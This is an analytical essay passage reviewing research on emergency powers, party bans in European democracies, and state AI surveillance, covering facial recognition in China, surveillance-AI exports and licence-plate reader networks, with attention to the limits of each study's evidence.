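In May 2022, as Hungary's pandemic emergency was about to end, Viktor Orbán's government amended the constitution and declared a new emergency because of the war in neighbouring Ukraine. Of the pandemic cases, this is the closest to the problem of authoritarian rivals, because Russia's aggression let a government friendly to Russia keep ruling by decree.

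#### Whether the public accepts such powers

Voters who approve of these powers will not do much to reverse them. The economist Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed people in 15 countries during the pandemic and found that many would trade civil liberties for better public health, especially those who felt more exposed to the disease. Willingness fell as the pandemic went on and then levelled off. Information about the trade-off changed people's answers.

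Darren Davis and Brian Silver found a similar pattern in a survey of Americans after the September 2001 attacks. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties, but those who distrusted the government were less willing to give liberties up. Both studies suggest that a government could win support for surveillance by stressing a foreign threat. But the studies were about disease and terrorism, and a rival state may frighten people less because the danger seems more remote. They also measured what people said they would accept, which may differ from how they would react to a police search of their own messages.

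### Which parties democracies ban

*Mapping 'Militant Democracy'* (Bourne and Casal Bértoa, 2017) surveyed 37 European democracies from 1945 to 2015 and found 52 party bans across 20 of them, so the practice is not unique to Germany. Countries that had lived under authoritarian rule were only slightly more likely to have banned a party (15 of 26) than the others (5 of 11). With so few countries, that difference could easily be chance.

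The sample is uneven, with 16 of the bans in Turkey. Across the whole sample, ten bans were in new democracies, 23 in incomplete ones and 19 in established ones. Half of the banned parties were minor, with at most one or two per cent of the vote. Another 14 were large enough to affect elections or the formation of governments. Seven were former ruling parties, such as the Italian Fascists and several Soviet-era Communist parties.

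With Turkey included, separatist and minority nationalist parties were the largest group of banned parties. Most of these bans cited violence or extremism as well as separatism, but the pattern is still a warning that states often use party bans to protect their territory, which is a different aim from protecting democracy.

The survey offers little guidance on the AfD. Among established democracies, the closest comparison is the Flemish Block in Belgium, which won 24 per cent of the vote in Flanders in 2004. Later that year the courts ruled that it had broken the law against racism. The ruling threatened its state funding and its access to the media, and the party dissolved itself and returned as Flemish Interest (Vlaams Belang). Bourne and Casal Bértoa count this as a ban, although no court had ordered the party to close.

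#### Whether bans and prosecutions weaken a movement

Bourne and Casal Bértoa counted bans but did not measure their effects. Their related paper, *Prescribing Democracy?* (Casal Bértoa and Bourne, 2015), compares how bans in Germany, Spain and Turkey affected the stability of the party system, which is not quite the same as the strength of the targeted movement. Three countries are also too few to separate the effect of a ban from that of other events. According to the paper's abstract, it is commonly feared that a ban drives supporters towards violence, but researchers have mostly neglected what bans do to party systems.

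Flemish Interest shows how hard the effect is to measure. Its predecessor, the Flemish Block, had won 24 per cent of the vote in Flanders. Flemish Interest won 6 per cent in 2014 and 23 per cent in 2024, so the court case could have looked like a success in 2014 and a failure ten years later. A more moderate nationalist party, the N-VA, won over many of the party's voters before 2014, which probably explains much of the fall.

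Prosecutions of individual politicians are easier to study, because researchers can survey the same voters before and after. Joost van Spanje and Claes de Vreese did this when a Dutch court ordered the prosecution of the anti-immigration politician Geert Wilders for hate speech in January 2009. Support for his party immediately rose by one to five percentage points among people who moderately favoured the assimilation of minorities. This is better evidence for the martyr effect that Markus Söder fears than anything in the party-ban literature. But unlike a banned party, Wilders could still stand for election and benefit from the publicity.

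### AI surveillance around the world

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, published the first broad count of AI surveillance in 2019. His index found it in at least 75 of 176 countries. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024) recounts that governments in 56 of those countries used it in projects to make cities "safe". About half of the advanced democracies had it, a larger share than among closed autocracies. The index is now mainly of historical interest. It recorded whether a country had such systems, not how it used them, and it relied on one full-time researcher and volunteers.

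The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues studied the effects of AI surveillance in China by matching local unrest with police purchases of facial recognition. Unrest led local governments to buy more of the software, and fewer people protested afterwards. To test whether the technology caused the decline, they used the weather, since people protest less in the rain. Good weather brought out fewer protesters in places that had bought more of the technology. Feldstein told Olvera that security agencies often exaggerate what their systems can do, so part of the effect may come from people's belief that the cameras will recognise them.

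That is good evidence that AI surveillance can suppress protest, but it comes from a country where protesters risk prison. In a democracy, people who recognise the same kind of camera may have much less to fear from it.

#### Exports to weak and mature democracies

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy from China, even after accounting for wealth and distance. In autocracies and weak democracies, a one standard deviation increase in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a Chinese deal that year. Mature democracies showed no such pattern.

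In the same study, election quality declined in those of 46 autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. American exports had a similar but less certain association with decline, so the seller's political system may matter less than the buyer's. Imports were not associated with a decline among 45 mature democracies.

The finding for mature democracies is only mildly reassuring. After controlling for total AI imports and unrest, the estimated fall on the study's index is 0.69 for weak democracies and autocracies and 0.16 for mature democracies. The 95 per cent range for mature democracies runs from a fall of about 0.63 to a rise of about 0.31, so their decline could be nearly as large as the one estimated for the other group.

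The index also measures elections, including whether the opposition may run and whether the media are biased. It could miss secret surveillance of journalists or of an opposition campaign if the vote itself went ahead normally. The import data leave out systems that a country buys from its own companies, which matters most for the United States. The data end in 2021, before governments could use language models to read and summarise people's messages.

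Beraja and colleagues think the decline in weaker states more likely came from governments seeking control, which bought surveillance and weakened elections at the same time, than from the technology itself. They also found that 1 of 21 heavy importers among these states later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers. If the six states that became consolidated democracies had been spread at random between the two groups, one or none would have been a heavy importer about 11 per cent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that surveillance entrenches autocrats.

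### Licence-plate readers and five other systems

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares how six systems work: the Xinjiang police platform, facial recognition in the Moscow metro, British facial recognition vans, an Israeli military targeting system, software for detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam, and the American network of licence-plate readers run by the company Flock Safety. The study found many of the same features enabling authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, including databases joined together for policing and safeguards that users could ignore. The researchers had expected these features to differ greatly between the two.

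A licence-plate reader photographs each passing car, and software records the plate number, time and place. A search across thousands of cameras can show where someone has driven. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities. Its customers include police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations. These customers own the data their cameras collect. Private customers face weaker oversight than the police, and informal data sharing has let federal agents get round state laws that restrict access.

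Users must record why they are searching, but many give reasons too vague for an auditor to check. The news site 404 Media reported in 2025 that a Texas officer had searched cameras across the country, including in states where abortion was legal, for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety.

No president designed this network or could abolish it with one order. Sania and colleagues argue that this fragmentation is itself dangerous, because the company, its customers and the police can each treat misuse as someone else's responsibility. Dividing power does not always protect people, since having thousands of separate owners does little good if one officer can search all their cameras at once.

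The study shows that democracies use systems with dangerous features, but it doesn't show that being a democracy makes no difference. It covers well-documented systems and leaves the features that limit harm for later research. Its evidence suggests that those features matter. Outside evaluators tested only the British and Dutch systems. Amsterdam scrapped its fraud detector after audits found that it wrongly flagged foreigners more often, while the authorities in Xinjiang and Moscow kept expanding their systems.

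None of these studies isolates the effect of AI surveillance on a consolidated democracy. The Chinese study comes closest to measuring cause and effect, but in an autocracy. The export study includes mature democracies but measures only an association, and the six case studies do not measure effects. A better test would compare similar cities in one democracy that introduced the same system at different times, and check whether people then attended fewer protests or journalists lost sources. This comparison would be possible with license plate readers, which American towns have adopted and, in some cases, given up.
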